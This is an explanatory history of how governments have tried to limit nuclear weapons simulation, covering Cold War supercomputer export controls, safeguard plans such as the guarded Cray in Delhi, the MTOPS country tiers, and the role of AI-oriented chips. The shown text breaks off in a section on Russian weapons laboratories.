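# Controls on Simulating Nuclear Weapons with Supercomputers and AI

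## What nuclear weapons simulation is and why governments try to limit it

Nuclear weapons simulation is the use of computers to calculate how a nuclear explosive behaves, how its explosion affects its surroundings, or how a nuclear conflict might unfold. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, used the computing power available to them to work out whether a weapon was feasible in size and weight, according to *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Since the 1990s, when the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China stopped test explosions, scientists have had to use simulation to answer many questions they used to answer with tests.

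Governments try to limit who can simulate nuclear weapons because a state with a fast computer, the right program and good data could improve its weapons, or prepare to use them, without an explosion that others would detect. The limits are hard to write because the computers and much of the software are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and weapons applications. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) lists weapons design alongside weather analysis, car-crash simulation, seismic prospecting and drug design. Its co-authors came from both sides of the Cold War, and one of the Russians had headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a centre of Soviet nuclear weapons design.

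### Design, effects and planning

Design simulation computes how a nuclear explosive device behaves. Very few institutions do it, and nearly all of them are weapons laboratories in nuclear-armed states. In the United States, these laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Much of their work concerns existing weapons. Materials age, suppliers stop making the original materials, and factories change their methods, so the laboratories have to judge whether a warhead still matches the design they certified when they could conduct nuclear tests. The calculations are demanding because a small disturbance early in the process can greatly change the energy released. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the largest single runs take weeks to months on the fastest class of machine. No computation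 can yet capture every relevant scale of length and time.

Effects simulation takes the explosion as given and computes what it does to people, buildings, equipment and the environment. It covers blast, heat, radiation, the electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics, and smoke from fires. Its users are much more varied. Civil defence planners use it to estimate which shelters would hold and how many burn patients would reach hospitals. Engineers use it to harden electronics and vehicles so that they keep working through radiation and shock. *Nuclear Weapons Effects Technology*, a 1998 US Defense Department survey, listed five countries without nuclear weapons of their own (Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Canada) among those that had developed relevant equipment and specialised software.

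Climate scientists also run effects simulations, and most of this work is public. Congress asked for a new review of nuclear war's longer-term consequences, and the National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee needed classified access for one phase, to examine how government models describe the particles that explosions and fires would throw into the air. Its later work was unclassified. The committee ran no models itself. It was cautious about the existing ones, finding that nobody has good data on what would burn in a modern city and that the fire models handle rubble and dense streets badly. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided over the climatic effects.

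Military staffs do most of the third activity, planning how nuclear weapons would be used. They model which weapons might go to which targets, in what order, and what each side would have left afterwards. This can take little computing power. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, observed that battlefield management software depends heavily on collecting data from many sources at once, and that commercial laptops can run it in the field. Outsiders lack the information to put into the models, such as target lists, doctrine and knowledge of the opponent's forces. Rough public scenarios exist because climate researchers need a starting point. The 2025 National Academies report offers four, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and a single detonation. It faults some earlier studies for assuming that a state would fire its whole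 arsenal, when about half is more likely.

Design simulation estimates the energy and radiation that a device releases, effects simulation uses such figures to estimate damage, and planners use the damage estimates. The US programme that replaced testing with simulation covers more than one of these activities, because the U.S. Code (2021) calls for both better modelling of how weapons perform over time and above-ground experiments on weapons effects.

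### Why effects simulation worries governments

Although effects simulations do not show how to build a bomb, governments worry about them because a state that has a bomb, or expects to get one, still has to know what it will do.

Targeting is the clearest example, because a planner who wants to destroy a buried bunker or a missile silo has to know how shock travels to it. Some effects leave no visible damage, and *Nuclear Weapons Effects Technology* concluded that a state hoping to exploit those effects would need both simulation and computer codes checked against experiment.

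Hardening missiles and satellites to keep working near a nuclear explosion is often defensive, but a state that plans to launch a nuclear strike and withstand retaliation also needs it. The 1998 survey treated an interest in testing electronics at the radiation levels typical of nuclear weapons as a sign that a country was planning for nuclear combat, "whether as a user or as a victim of the weapon". This indicator cannot distinguish a state that plans to attack from one that fears being attacked.

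States also use simulation to assess how their own forces and their opponents' would fare in a nuclear explosion. Only a full-scale nuclear explosion produces all the effects together, so a state that has given up such explosions has to rely on calculation and on laboratory machines that imitate individual effects.

Effects simulation by a country seeking its first weapon is less worrying than the list above suggests, and the same survey gives the reasons. Much of what is known about weapons effects has been in print for decades, notably in Glasstone and Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, so a newcomer would have to learn something useful beyond it to justify the expense of simulation. A planner without good codes would probably rely on blast, shock and heat. The capability matters more to a state that already has an arsenal and wants it to work during a nuclear exchange.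 That judgement dates from 1998, and computing has become far cheaper since, though measurements from real nuclear explosions have not.

### Machine, software and data

A credible simulation needs a computer, software that models the physics, experimental data to check the results against, and people who can tell a sound result from one that is plausible but wrong.

A state can buy a supercomputer or build one by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. But a supercomputer hardly matters for designing the simplest weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, cites an Energy Department finding that personal computers are adequate for the rudimentary designs within reach of an emerging nuclear state.

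Software can be copied, but a thief who copies a program without its source code, the text that programmers write and can read, gets something hard to change. In 1994, Goodman and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to move the system software of a parallel supercomputer to different hardware without the source code. The programs that matter most here are hydrocodes, which compute how materials move and deform under extreme pressure, as in impacts and explosions. (The name comes from hydrodynamics, because under enough pressure solid metal flows much like a liquid.) In outline, a hydrocode divides an object into many small cells. For each cell, it applies the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, along with a description of how the material responds to being squeezed and heated. It then advances time by a tiny step and repeats the calculation. Researchers use hydrocodes to study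 meteorite craters and the shields that protect spacecraft from debris.

A state can get the data it needs for simulation only by doing experiments or from someone else who has done them. Simulation codes contain approximations, which users adjust until the results agree with measurements. According to the National Academies, American weapons codes still rely heavily on results from underground tests and are not predictive outside the range of those results. Even a change in a weapon's age or manufacture may put it outside that range. Codes that simulate the effects of nuclear weapons have the same problem. *Nuclear Weapons Effects Technology* warned that predictions from codes that nobody has compared with experiment may be wrong, and that the details of the experiments are mostly unavailable. Laboratory simulators can provide some of the missing data, but they are expensive and few reproduce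 more than one effect.

An Energy Department study summarised by GAO found that a supercomputer's value to a weapons programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, more importantly, on good test data. According to the study, China could potentially benefit most, particularly under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could perhaps make better use of faster machines after their explosions of May 1998, because they now had measurements to check simulations against. Russia, with its long testing record, stood to gain less. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that a country with test data can use computing to reduce or eliminate further tests, and so hide its progress. Limits on computer sales therefore do little to prevent a first crude bomb, but they have a better chance of slowing a state that has already tested and wants a more advanced weapon.

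### Measuring a computer

Limits on hardware are usually set in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a million teraflops. The fastest machine in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, is second.

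Comparing computers' speeds requires knowing the precision of the numbers they use. Scientific simulation has traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic, or FP64, in which each number carries about sixteen significant digits. Precision matters because a simulation takes many steps, each starting from the rounded result of the one before, so small errors can accumulate. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, and their chips do a large share of their work in 16 or 8 bits. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. The supercomputer ranking measures 64-bit speed, and LineShine reached the top using only general-purpose processors, without the accelerator chips common in AI (Shilov, 2026, *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US' El Capitan*).

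Chipmakers now design mainly for AI customers, and the gap between chips' low-precision and 64-bit speeds has widened. Nvidia's B200 chip multiplies matrices about 112 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, according to specifications collected in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). On the later B300, the ratio is about 7,700. A chip can therefore be very fast for AI and still be poorly suited to traditional simulation.

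Researchers disagree about whether software can close that gap. The Ozaki scheme splits each 64-bit number into several low-precision pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast AI circuits and reassembles the answer. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that this removes much of the need for 64-bit hardware, and notes that Nvidia built such emulation into its mathematical library in October 2025. But Świrydowicz and colleagues, who profiled 47 workloads from eleven scientific programs and benchmarks, estimate that the method suits less than a tenth of scientific computing, the part that multiplies large, dense matrices. They work for AMD, Nvidia's competitor, though their figures show 64-bit speed falling behind in AMD's own newer chips as well. Their case looks like the stronger one for hydrocodes, because most of the work in those programs is not large matrix multiplication.

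Headline speed can also mislead because processors often sit idle waiting for data from memory. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that memory speed had fallen further and further behind arithmetic speed on the leading machines. On a second benchmark, which involves the scattered memory access common in real simulations, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, a hundredth of its headline figure. A rule that counts only theoretical operations will therefore overrate some machines and underrate others.

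### Where a control can act

The four things governments can control are hardware, software, information and use. *Export Controls*, an explainer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes similar rules on equipment, software and information, and on the people and countries that receive them.

A hardware control usually works through a control list, an official list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. According to *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 Stanford study, such a control on computers can work only if important security problems really need a powerful machine, countries of concern have the skill to pursue those problems, and the machines have features that make them controllable. Software has its own entries on the control lists.

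Information controls cover test results, weapon descriptions and know-how, whether on paper or in someone's head. PNNL reminds its staff that a phone call or a conference talk can count as an export.

Use is the hardest of the four to police. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, or by whom, even if the item is not on any control list. It directly targets what governments care about, but enforcing it requires finding out what the computer is doing. GAO reported that American officials who visited exported computers in the 1990s could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Some governments, including China's, had refused the visits. Usage logs help a little because they show who ran which program and for how long, but Goodman and colleagues cautioned that this is not enough to identify the problem the program was solving.

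Every measure that governments have tried faces the difficulty that nuclear weapons simulations share physics and equations with ordinary programs. Of the eleven programs and benchmarks that AMD's researchers ran, three deal with hydrodynamics and two with the transport of neutrons or other particles. These are ordinary tools for testing chips, but the same physics matters in a nuclear weapon. The differences often lie in the object that the user describes to the program, the data available to check the answer, and the reason for asking. US classification guidance has treated basic theory of hydrodynamics and radiation transport as open to anyone, but work on the same subjects as secret once it reveals an interest in weapon design or becomes important to it.

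## 1945 to 1990: secret codes, controlled computers and guarded sales

Weapons physics and civilian science share so many programs partly because bomb designers were among the first people to use computers. During the Second World War, Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, had rooms full of people working desk calculators and, from 1944, IBM punched-card machines. ENIAC, the American machine often called the first general-purpose electronic computer, came too late for the war. The army had paid for it to calculate artillery tables, but its first big job, in December 1945, was a Los Alamos problem about whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Soon afterwards the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method, which follows many imaginary particles through random collisions and averages the results. They wanted it for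 simulating neutrons in weapons, and hospitals now also use it to plan radiotherapy.

The weapons laboratories kept buying the fastest machines for decades. In 1976 Los Alamos took the first Cray-1, the computer that made Cray Research the leading supercomputer company. Cray's first paying customer was an American centre for weather and climate research, so Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for strict export controls, overstated the case when he wrote in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990) that the supercomputer was invented to design nuclear weapons.

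The first generations of nuclear weapons needed very little computing by later standards. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. A Cray X-MP of the early 1980s peaked at about 235 million operations a second, according to *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress. Today's fastest supercomputer is some nine billion times faster than the Cray. According to the study, the United States developed highly advanced weapons on machines far weaker than those on sale in 1994, and the Soviet Union and China managed with less computing power.

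Designers made up for the missing computation with caution and experiments. The first American weapons had large margins for error, which made them bulky and heavy. According to an Energy Department report quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, designers ran 180 tests involving high explosives for a 1955 weapon and fewer than five for one from the mid-1980s. Both sides could use such figures in the later dispute over whether fast computers matter to new nuclear states.

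### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The first American controls covered information. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear materials for them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, but Restricted Data is secret from its creation until the government declassifies it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". A simulation program that contains weapon design information is therefore Restricted Data from the moment it is written.

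The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for people outside government. In principle, a physicist who has never held a security clearance could create Restricted Data at home. The government has tried only once to enforce that reading in court against a publisher.

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland, who had no security clearance, had put the article together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about the arms race. The government sued, arguing that parts of the article were Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had got them. In March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish it. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help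 another country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

So no higher court has decided whether the government can suppress weapons information that a private person has worked out from open sources. Warren's order was a trial judge's temporary ruling, and other courts need not follow it. The law is equally unsettled for anyone who writes a weapons simulation from published physics.

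### From DYNA3D to LS-DYNA

Some of the software that the weapons laboratories wrote became entirely civilian. The standard example is DYNA3D. John Hallquist, an engineer at the Livermore laboratory, began writing it in 1976 because the laboratory wanted to know how a nuclear bomb dropped from a low-flying aircraft would withstand hitting the ground. Answering this required modeling the strength of the casing and the parts inside it, but not the nuclear explosion. Like a hydrocode, DYNA3D divides objects into small pieces and time into tiny steps. It also checks continually which surfaces have collided.

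Livermore released DYNA3D's source code in 1978. Car companies had much the same problem as the bomb engineers, because a car body crumples in about a tenth of a second and crash-testing prototypes is expensive. The French company ESI drew on DYNA3D for its crash program, PAM-CRASH. In the late 1980s Hallquist set up his own company to develop and sell a version called LS-DYNA, which became one of the car industry's standard tools. Engineers also use it to study bird strikes on jet engines and the stamping of sheet metal.

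Livermore could release the program because it did not contain descriptions of the laboratory's bombs, which Livermore kept secret. The laboratory did not release the programs that compute the nuclear explosion, so the release does not show that weapons codes in general can safely be made public.

### CoCom and computers

The main Cold War control on computers themselves was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and each government issued or refused licences. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes the lists as broad and clear, but says that support for a tight embargo began to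 weaken in the 1960s, as European firms became serious competitors and Washington overused its controls.

American policy on computers distinguished between selling a machine and teaching someone to make one. After a study of computer exports to Communist countries, the United States barred the export to the Soviet Union of computer-manufacturing know-how and of equipment for making integrated circuits, according to a December letter from the White House's Council on International Economic Policy (1976). The distinction makes sense, because a computer is obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. The letter also mentions the approach's weakness, a Soviet programme to obtain the forbidden devices covertly.

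Soviet computing did fall behind, although the country's own economic system was also to blame. Goodman and colleagues found that in the early 1990s Russian industry still could not make a chip as densely packed as Intel's 386, which was by then common in personal computers. But Soviet scientists had worked hard on mathematical models and algorithms that got more out of slow machines, and the Russian co-authors thought these efforts were very successful for high-priority applications. One of these co-authors was from Arzamas-16 and so was well placed to judge, but may also have been proud of the work.

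### The supercomputer safeguard plans

CoCom's lists could block the export of a supercomputer to Moscow, but they couldn't stop a Soviet scientist from using one in Illinois. The State Department's secret papers for an August 1985 meeting, *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), complain that scientists from CoCom's target countries had already had hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. The papers count only 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's, and only six of these were at American universities.

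In 1984 the United States sought agreement on controlling sales with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Both governments then made foreign sales conditional on barring nationals of CoCom's target countries from using the machines. They kept the arrangement secret. Japan also applied the rule at home and had refused about three dozen visas by August 1985, which embarrassed the Americans, who had no domestic rule. US officials met to consider whether to keep such visitors out through the visa system, allow a few exceptions, or let them submit programs for a computing centre's staff to screen and run. Officials expected centre managers to dislike screening and running the programs. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for new university centres, said there were too many remote terminals to guard. The officials postponed a decision on university machines until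 they had talked to the universities.

Milhollin describes the 1984 accord as a promise not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons. The accord may have included such a promise, but the 1985 papers, from the officials who negotiated it, describe limits on access. By November 1986 the two governments were agreeing on how to compete for a sale to India, which had refused to sign the treaty.

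Buyers had to accept a safeguard plan, which set written conditions on how they would run the machine. The plans began as informal guidelines that American manufacturers worked out with a group of agencies under the Commerce Department. Goodman and colleagues divide the measures into "hard" controls, which try to prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which try to detect it.

The hard controls barred restricted nationals from the building and tightly limited who got a password. They specified which programs could run and under what conditions, and forbade any connection to networks or remote terminals. Under the soft controls, staff kept secure usage logs and inspected them every day. They also recorded how each program behaved as it ran, including its processor use and its data transfers to and from storage, and looked for attempts to break in.

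A later standard plan gives a better idea of the daily work involved. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, dates from after 2006, so it doesn't show how a 1980s contract was worded. Under the plan, the buyer's security staff are responsible for watching the computer round the clock, inspecting programs, removing any that break the licence, and changing passwords at unpredictable intervals. The buyer must keep the logs for two years, get permission before upgrading the machine, and let American officials in at short notice to examine the software, the logs and the list of users. American rules still require a signed plan for some destinations, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces them.

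### The Cray in Delhi

India's purchase of a Cray for its weather service tested how the system treated a country that was neither an ally nor an adversary. India had carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974, which it called peaceful, and it bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union. But it also depended on the monsoon, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while a less powerful computer would need more than 150.

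India wanted at least two recent-model supercomputers. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the government, said India would not pull old machines out of America's "garbage pit". After a year of deadlock, negotiators agreed on safeguards in New Delhi in December 1986. The terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a general belief that the Americans had dropped their demands for American operators and surprise inspections. India had objected to both as infringements of its sovereignty. In a March 1987 letter, now in the National Security Archive, President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards provided a "satisfactory base" for the sale.

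The choice of model took another half year. India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but got the single-processor XMP-14, in a $20 million deal that the two governments signed in October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called it the first sale of its kind to a non-Western country. In 1987, the minister K. Natwar Singh told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller model met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one.

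If he was right about the processors, the downgrade added little to the protection that the guards and the rules about use provided. A second processor can at best roughly double a machine's speed, so a weapons designer with the XMP-14 would have waited perhaps twice as long for the same answer.

The safeguards seem to have been strict, despite American concessions in 1986. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the machine was under direct American security until 1994. A recollection in the magazine Geospatial World mentions a "US-appointed gatekeeper" who watched who came in and what they processed. The writer's colleagues were working with radar images that each took 8 to 18 hours to process on their own computer, but the gatekeeper's presence effectively ruled out using the Cray. In 1992 the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers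 who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and complained of American highhandedness. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray Research cited the same press reports as proof that the safeguards worked.

### India builds its own machines

In August 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, to build a supercomputer in three years. Its budget was about $12 million, less than the price of the Cray deal. The centre's website says India founded it because the United States had denied it supercomputers, which is only partly true, since Cray did sell India an XMP-14. A paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, gives two motives, the delays over the Cray and a belief that India had the talent to build a supercomputer itself.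 A timeline in the Archives at NCBS, a research institute in Bangalore, shows that India's aerospace laboratory had a parallel computer project running in 1986, before the Americans had agreed to sell anything. The dispute probably added money and urgency to work that Indian engineers would have tried anyway.

C-DAC linked as many as 256 small processors that anyone could buy, rather than trying to copy a Cray. These included the transputer, a British chip designed to be connected to others of its kind, whose makers had produced more than a million. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991. The work took 300 person-years, according to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*. By 1993 the machine had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. A PARAM cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray.

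Meanwhile a second Cray sale had collapsed. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered a $10 million machine, and Cray built it in about 1990. American agencies argued for two years about how to prevent its use in weapons work, until India gave up in December 1992. Auerbach describes the computer sitting in a Wisconsin factory, useful only for testing spare parts because nobody else wanted such old technology. By then the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray.

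Milhollin told Auerbach that India's having to build its own computer vindicated the policy, and that nobody should sell an assault rifle to a man just because he can make a pistol. The pistol stood for India's computer, but that had the higher headline speed. His case was stronger on usefulness, because programmers had to rewrite their software to spread it over hundreds of processors, which Goodman and colleagues thought harder than building the hardware. But India could use its own machines for whatever it liked and sell them to anyone. The bodies that began building parallel computers from 1989 included the kind of users the guards in Delhi were there to keep out, such as the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the heart of the Indian nuclear programme, and the defence research organisation.

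### What the safeguards could detect, and at what cost

A guard's chance of catching a weapons calculation depended mostly on what else the computer was doing. The Delhi machine ran a single forecasting program on a single kind of data, and even Milhollin thought an audit would easily reveal any other work. He said the same of an IBM supercomputer in Brazil that handled only seismic data for oil exploration.

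He was much more sceptical of the sales to universities in Brazil, Israel and India that American officials were considering in 1990. Hundreds of people there would run many different programs, and an inspector would have to tell simulated airflow around an aircraft's nose from simulated airflow around a missile's. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes an American official as saying that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Companies that rent out computing power today have the same trouble telling customers' jobs apart.

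The State Department papers make a more modest case for monitoring as a deterrent: foreign scientists were unlikely to do serious military work on an American machine if they believed that someone might be watching. This is plausible and does not require the watcher to understand every program, but it is nearly impossible to check. In the publicly known incidents in Delhi, people asked openly and were refused, which shows that the rules on access worked but not whether an approved user could have secretly run a different calculation.

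Guarding exported computers also did not protect those in the United States. Milhollin cites a 1988 congressional investigation that found that two Israelis who had been refused access to Los Alamos connected to one of its Cray supercomputers by telephone line, with a technician's help, and used it for weapons work.

The safeguards delayed the buyer and hurt its pride. India had a $20 million computer that many of its own scientists could not use. Cray's losses are harder to add up. It lost at least one sale and gained a cheap competitor, but its main markets were elsewhere. By Milhollin's figures, it had sold about 140 supercomputers in the United States and 100 to allies and other developed countries. Governments also had to pay for inspections. IBM's proposed sale to Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft maker, was worth $400,000, and Milhollin estimated that a few years of proper inspections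 would cost more than the profit.

Johnston judges that the system was effective until the mid-to-late 1980s, because supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on the manufacturer's help to keep running. After that, ordinary machines began to catch up, and manufacturers wanted to know exactly which of their products counted as supercomputers. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million operations a second. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced it with thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 million, depending on the country. By the early 1990s IBM had nearly 100,000 of its workstations in use around the world, and was advertising that a cluster of them had replaced a Cray X-MP at Livermore, the same model as the computer under guard in Delhi.

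## 1990 to 2006: the end of testing and the speed limits on exported computers

Supercomputers became harder to control just as the American weapons laboratories came to depend on them more. On 23 September 1992 the United States conducted the last nuclear test of its Cold War programme, under the Nevada desert. Congress then voted for a nine-month moratorium, and President Clinton extended it the following year.

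### Maintaining weapons without testing them

According to the National Academies, designers had used calculations to judge whether a design was feasible and underground explosions to find out whether it worked. Without new tests, the laboratories had to apply old measurements to weapons that were changing as they aged.

In 1993 Congress ordered a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep the arsenal reliable without nuclear explosions. Laboratory staff take warheads apart to inspect them and do experiments on materials and components. Some experiments use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. None reproduces a whole nuclear explosion, so the laboratories rely on simulation to work out what the separate results mean for a complete weapon.

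The existing programs had been written for machines weaker than a 1990s workstation, so they treated weapons in two dimensions and simplified much of the physics. Simulating corrosion or a crack on one side of a component requires three dimensions. The Energy Department therefore started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative in the mid-1990s to pay for new programs and much faster computers. Its target date was 2004, when nearly every American weapon would be at least 20 years old, the typical design lifetime, and fewer designers with testing experience would still be working. One of the first full three-dimensional simulations of a weapon used nearly a thousand years of computer time, spread over many processors.

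The new machines used commercial processors. ASCI Red, which the programme installed at the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, was the first computer to sustain a trillion operations a second. It ran on thousands of Pentium Pro chips, which Intel also sold for office computers.

### Why the test-ban treaty permits simulation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It has no clause on computing, so it does not restrict simulations. Such a clause would have been very hard to enforce, since the treaty's monitoring stations record ground tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces, and a computer running a weapons simulation produces none of these. The treaty would also have lost American support, because one of Clinton's conditions for backing a complete ban on explosions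 in 1995 was that the stewardship programme continue.

Critics thought this left a large gap. The treaty's preamble refers to constraining the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with building a new generation of weapons computers. India refused to sign, partly because the treaty left the established nuclear powers free to refine their arsenals in the laboratory. In the United States, some disarmament advocates expected the research to spread weapons knowledge through espionage or classification mistakes.

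Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said in 1999 that the laboratories were already modifying, improving and certifying warheads using only simulation. But he told the Los Angeles Times, for *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure*, that it was still unclear whether simulation alone could produce a new weapon. The distinction matters because modified versions of tested weapons are close to the designs measured in past tests, and new designs may not be. Modification has continued, and a history of the computing programme by the Department of Energy (2023) has chapters on the B61-12 bomb and the W80-4 missile warhead, both rebuilt versions of older weapons.

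Senate opponents of the treaty had the opposite worry, that simulation was too weak to keep the arsenal reliable. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

The gap in the treaty made computer exports look more dangerous, because if American laboratories could now do without tests, other countries might use American computers to do the same. Senator John Glenn, a leading supporter of strict controls, had warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal "without having to take the step of actually exploding" a device, according to Johnston.

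### MTOPS and the country tiers

To limit exports by speed, governments needed a single score for very different machines. In June 1990 CoCom, the Western allies' committee on exports to Communist countries, adopted one measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula counts the arithmetic that a computer's processors could do in a second if they were never idle, and adjusts for the length of the numbers. It includes whole-number arithmetic, which the older count of floating-point operations left out, so it can rate both office computers and Cray supercomputers. It doesn't account for how fast data arrives from memory.

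The United States and Japan agreed in June 1991 to treat any machine of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer, and foreign buyers of supercomputers usually had to accept safeguards. Desktop workstations soon reached that speed. When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in California in February 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the new threshold in February 1994.

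CoCom dissolved that year. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also maintains common control lists, but its members cannot veto one another's sales.

The Clinton administration then commissioned a study from Stanford University, *Building on the Basics*, in which Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed that the government choose a threshold between two limits. The lower limit was the speed of the fastest computer that nobody could realistically keep from spreading, because it was small, easy to upgrade and sold by many dealers. They put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. The upper limit was the speed at which important military uses began. They found one group of these uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

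In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, according to factors such as their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States. Exporters could sell any computer without a licence to Tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. For Tier 2, which included South America, South Korea and much of South-East Asia, they needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers and 2,000 for military customers or anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters could sell almost nothing to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

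The 2,000 figure is odd because it is well below the speed the Stanford team considered uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO, Congress's audit office, how they had arrived at the figure.

The thresholds for Tier 3 then rose six times in as many years, if the change of 1996 is included. These are the levels above which a sale needed a licence, mostly as McLoughlin and Fergusson record them:

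| Announced | Civilian customers (MTOPS) | Military or weapons-related customers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | same threshold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | same threshold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | same threshold |

Weapons laboratories still could not buy computers freely after the two columns were merged in 2000. A separate end-use control, dating from 1990, let the government require a licence for a sale that might help a weapons programme, whatever the machine's speed.

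The threshold for civilian customers rose 27-fold in six years. Much of the increase was meant to keep up with ordinary computers. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

The last increase raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The government chose that figure because it was the score of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, and it expected such servers to become common. A single Itanium scored about 6,500 MTOPS. GAO surveyed ten companies and found that only Unisys had such a server, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, an article on its review. GAO called the increase inadequately justified and said the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry.

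### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Under the 1996 rule, exporters had to work out whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian or military, and so whether to apply for a licence. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Russia's nuclear ministry had first tried to buy American computers openly. Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for export licences, and Russian officials argued that under a test ban they needed the computers to keep their weapons safe and reliable, much as the Americans did. One senior American official called the laboratories "the worst places in Russia to send a supercomputer". The US government refused both applications.

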